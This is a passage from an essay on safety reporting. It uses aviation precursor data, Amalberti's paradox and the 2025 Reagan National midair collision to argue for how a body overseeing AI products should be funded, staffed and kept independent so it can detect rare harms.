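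They turned to precursors, events that tend to come before a crash, such as two aircraft passing too close together. In 2007, the FAA and the airlines began to pool information on precursors, including flight recordings and the kind of voluntary pilot reports that NASA had been collecting since 1976.

Reagan National Airport near Washington shows why precursors are valuable. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners made 944,179 take-offs and landings there without hitting a helicopter. By the rule of three, this record could not rule out a collision rate of one in 315,000, which would mean almost one collision a year at that airport. Over the same period, according to Michigan Public (2025), airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times. These close encounters provided about 390 cases a month to study when there were no collisions.

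### Amalberti's paradox

René Amalberti, a French doctor and safety researcher, argued in 2001 that this approach has a limit. He thought that once a system had cut disasters to about one in ten million operations, more reporting and rules would no longer make it safer, though it would still need the existing ones to stay that safe.

He argues that in a dangerous system, the same failure keeps recurring, so reports of small failures help to prevent large ones. The disasters that remain in a very safe system come from unusual combinations of events that each looked harmless. Thousands of incident reports may contain nothing useful about the next disaster, and a rule written after the last one may never apply again.

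New rules can also make people worse at coping with the unexpected. Amalberti (2016), in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, describes total safety as the sum of imposed safety, which comes from rules, and managed safety, which comes from people's skill in handling surprises. Amalberti holds that large gains in imposed safety always reduce managed safety. For example, pilots who rarely depart from a procedure get little practice at coping when it fails.

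Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues (2007) add in *Errors and Failures* that organisations prefer to work on the problems they find easiest to grasp, such as technical faults and minor events, and neglect faults in how they are run. Gilbert and colleagues would treat errors as a normal part of any system and put more effort into people's ability to recover from them, though they admit that the public may find this hard to accept.

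One reply to Amalberti is that the limit has moved. Barnett and Torra found that the risk of death per boarding kept halving about every ten years, with no sign of slowing, and it is now below one in ten million. This doesn't quite refute him, because deaths per boarding and disasters per flight are different measures. But flying kept getting safer over decades in which airlines collected more and more reports.

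Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, agree with much of Amalberti's diagnosis but blame the way organisations use reports. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991 in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (correlation −0.82), and another in which passengers were more likely to die on airlines that reported fewer incidents. A low count may mean that staff have learned to keep quiet. Other organisations collect vast numbers of reports but hardly analyse them. Sujan (2016), in *Learning from incidents in health care*, describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where staff report so many incidents that nobody can study all of them in depth.

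For AI, the paradox will mostly matter later. A chatbot that always gives the wrong dose for one pair of drugs has a single, repeatable fault, and correcting it doesn't depend on predicting an unusual combination of events. This is true even if the fault does harm as rarely as the imaginary assistant's rare severe flaw, which injures one user in ten million a year, a rate that resembles Amalberti's limit. Amalberti's warning about skill may apply sooner. Pharmacists who find that an assistant's doses are almost always right may stop checking them, and near-miss reports would then fall because fewer people were catching the mistakes.

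### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American air accident since 2001.

The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a path on the FAA's charts that followed the Potomac River and passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing plane. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

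Controllers relied on helicopter crews to see planes and keep clear of them. The Black Hawk's crew twice told the controller they had the jet in sight. The cockpit recordings indicate that the crew never knew a collision was coming, according to the analysis from the investigators' final report, reproduced in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

Several organisations already held evidence of the danger:

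| Record | What it contained | Who held it | What they did with it before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that flags risky encounters | 15,214 close encounters from October 2021 to December 2024, 85 of them within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA | Reviewed its alerts mainly for broken rules |
| Radar tracks | 348 encounters within 500 feet from January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA | Did not use them to count close encounters |
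| Cockpit alarms that tell pilots to climb or descend | About 15 a month near the airport from April 2023 to March 2025 | FAA and, in part, airlines | Seldom told the helicopter operators involved |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports with information on close calls with helicopters from February 2020 to October 2024 | A programme shared by the FAA and airlines | Did not recognise the risk of a collision |
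| Army pilots' hazard reports | None about near collisions | Army | Had nothing to analyse |

The FAA's software produced 874 preliminary reports on the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff classified none of them as a near collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter crew that had promised to keep clear of a plane was usually within the rules.

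The airline, PSA, studied its own pilots' reports and cockpit alarms but could not see the FAA's data on close encounters. The Army neither took part in the shared programme nor asked the FAA for data. It also had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, because nobody had funded a requirement to introduce it. NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026) notes that 49 per cent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once, which monitoring would probably have revealed.

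Many helicopter operators didn't know they were setting off alarms in airliners. One of them changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

Controllers at the airport understood the problem. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled hearing little about why their superiors had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground. The agency should also have reviewed the route every year, but investigators found no evidence that it had.

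According to NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause was the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review routes and data or to act on recommendations, and the heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other. The report also cites the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the investigation produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations. One recommendation is to create a public database of close encounters, and another is for the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in such an encounter.

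On 11 March 2025 the NTSB called the arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and asked for restrictions on the route. Three days later the FAA permanently closed the stretch that the controllers had been worried about since 2013. Changes that need new laws have taken longer. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported in late July that the House and Senate had still not reconciled their competing bills.

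The crash only partly fits Amalberti's theory. Its final minutes involved an unlucky combination of events, including a blocked radio message and a last-minute change of runway. Too many warnings were also part of the problem. Earlier research had estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of controllers' conflict alerts were a nuisance, and an alert could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the crash. But the underlying danger was a fixed path under a runway approach, with hundreds of recorded encounters a month. Acting on the existing reports would have helped, though collecting more might not have.

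### What a safety body needs in quiet years

A safety body's income should depend on how much people use a product, because a budget that depends on recent disasters will shrink when the body succeeds. The vaccine levy and many of New Zealand's levies work this way. Ten cents a year for each of the imaginary assistant's 100 million users would raise $10 million a year.

The vaccine fund also shows what can go wrong with a levy. It holds more than $4 billion, but the law limits the court to eight special masters, so families can wait years for a decision. The fund pays for compensation and handling claims, while research into vaccine safety depends on what Congress grants each year. In 2024 a group of vaccine scientists led by Daniel Salmon proposed using the fund for that research too. From the start, an AI levy should pay for looking for harm as well as compensating it.

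Money has to go to people who have enough time for the work. Until shortly before the Washington crash, the Army brigade involved had one full-time safety manager for five battalions. That person could spend only half their time on flight safety and spent the rest on matters such as ground safety. The battalion's safety officer, who was also a pilot, spent about a quarter of their time on aviation safety.

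Staff also need practice, which is hard to get when serious failures are rare. The NTSB's investigators stay in practice partly because small private aircraft crash more than a thousand times a year in the United States. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the image of a harmless bag to test whether the screener spots it. An AI safety office could similarly test its analysts by mixing invented reports of a dangerous dose with real ones, as long as it removed the invented ones afterwards.

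Someone must also have a duty to answer warnings. Samuel Boyden heard nothing back about Firestone's tyres for well over a year, and the Washington controllers got little more response. The Department of Transportation has to reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days, but the reply can be a refusal. In November 2024 the FAA declined to require more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. Investigators later found that such equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. A useful duty would require the company or agency to publish its reasons, the data behind them and a date for reconsidering the question. It should cover warnings from staff as well as from official investigators.

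The people who judge the warnings should not answer to whoever made the product. The FAA designed the helicopter routes, ran the control tower and reviewed the tower's close calls. In 2004 it had set up an office to oversee its air traffic service, but that office was also part of the FAA. The NTSB was independent, but it investigated Route 4 only after people had died, and the FAA repeatedly failed to give it information it requested. The changes at the American health agencies suggest that a body that investigates AI would also need some protection from politicians, such as fixed terms for its members and a requirement to publish its evidence.

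### Signs that nobody is listening

A quiet year may mean that a product is safe or that the system for noticing harm has broken down. Some warning signs are easy to check:

- **Reports fall while use rises.** If reports drop from 1,000 to 800 while conversations double, the rate per conversation has fallen by 60 per cent. To see whether the product has really improved, an agency could question a random sample of users, as the maker of the glaucoma drops did by phone.
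- **A group that should see problems reports none.** Pilots in the Army brigade filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash.
- **Reviewers never treat an alert as serious.** All 874 of the FAA's preliminary reports ended this way. An office that has not raised a false alarm for years has probably set its threshold too high.
- **Staff stop recording their decisions.** In 2023 the Washington tower dropped its rule that supervisors must log when and why they gave one controller both the helicopters and the planes. One controller was doing both jobs on the night of the crash.
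- **People speak up only when they leave.** One FAA safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final.

None of these signs is conclusive, and managers could manipulate most of them. For example, a company could raise its number of reports by counting trivial complaints. An outside auditor should therefore choose which signs to check and vary the selection from time to time.

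### Whether rare failures justify the cost

Some people will object that all this is too expensive for failures that hardly ever happen. For a single rare severe flaw, the objection is reasonable. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. Even if all ten of the assistant's yearly injuries were fatal, preventing them would be worth about $137 million a year, close to the NTSB's budget. The same money might save more lives on the roads, where about 40,000 Americans die each year.

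But a safety body would look for many flaws in many products, and the widespread ones would account for much of its value. The raised-risk flaw adds 50,000 cases of depression a year. If each case does only $5,000 of harm, the total is $250 million. The $2 losses add up to $200 million, though an economist would count much of that as a transfer from users to companies rather than a loss to society.

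Acting on a warning can also be much harder than noticing it. The FAA already had the radar tracks and software it needed to count close encounters around Washington, so counting them would have taken little effort. Moving helicopters away from the runway, or letting fewer planes land each hour, would have inconvenienced the Army, the airlines and their passengers. An AI developer would face a similar choice if it saw signs in its own logs that a popular feature was making some users depressed. It could check fairly easily, but removing the feature might drive customers away.
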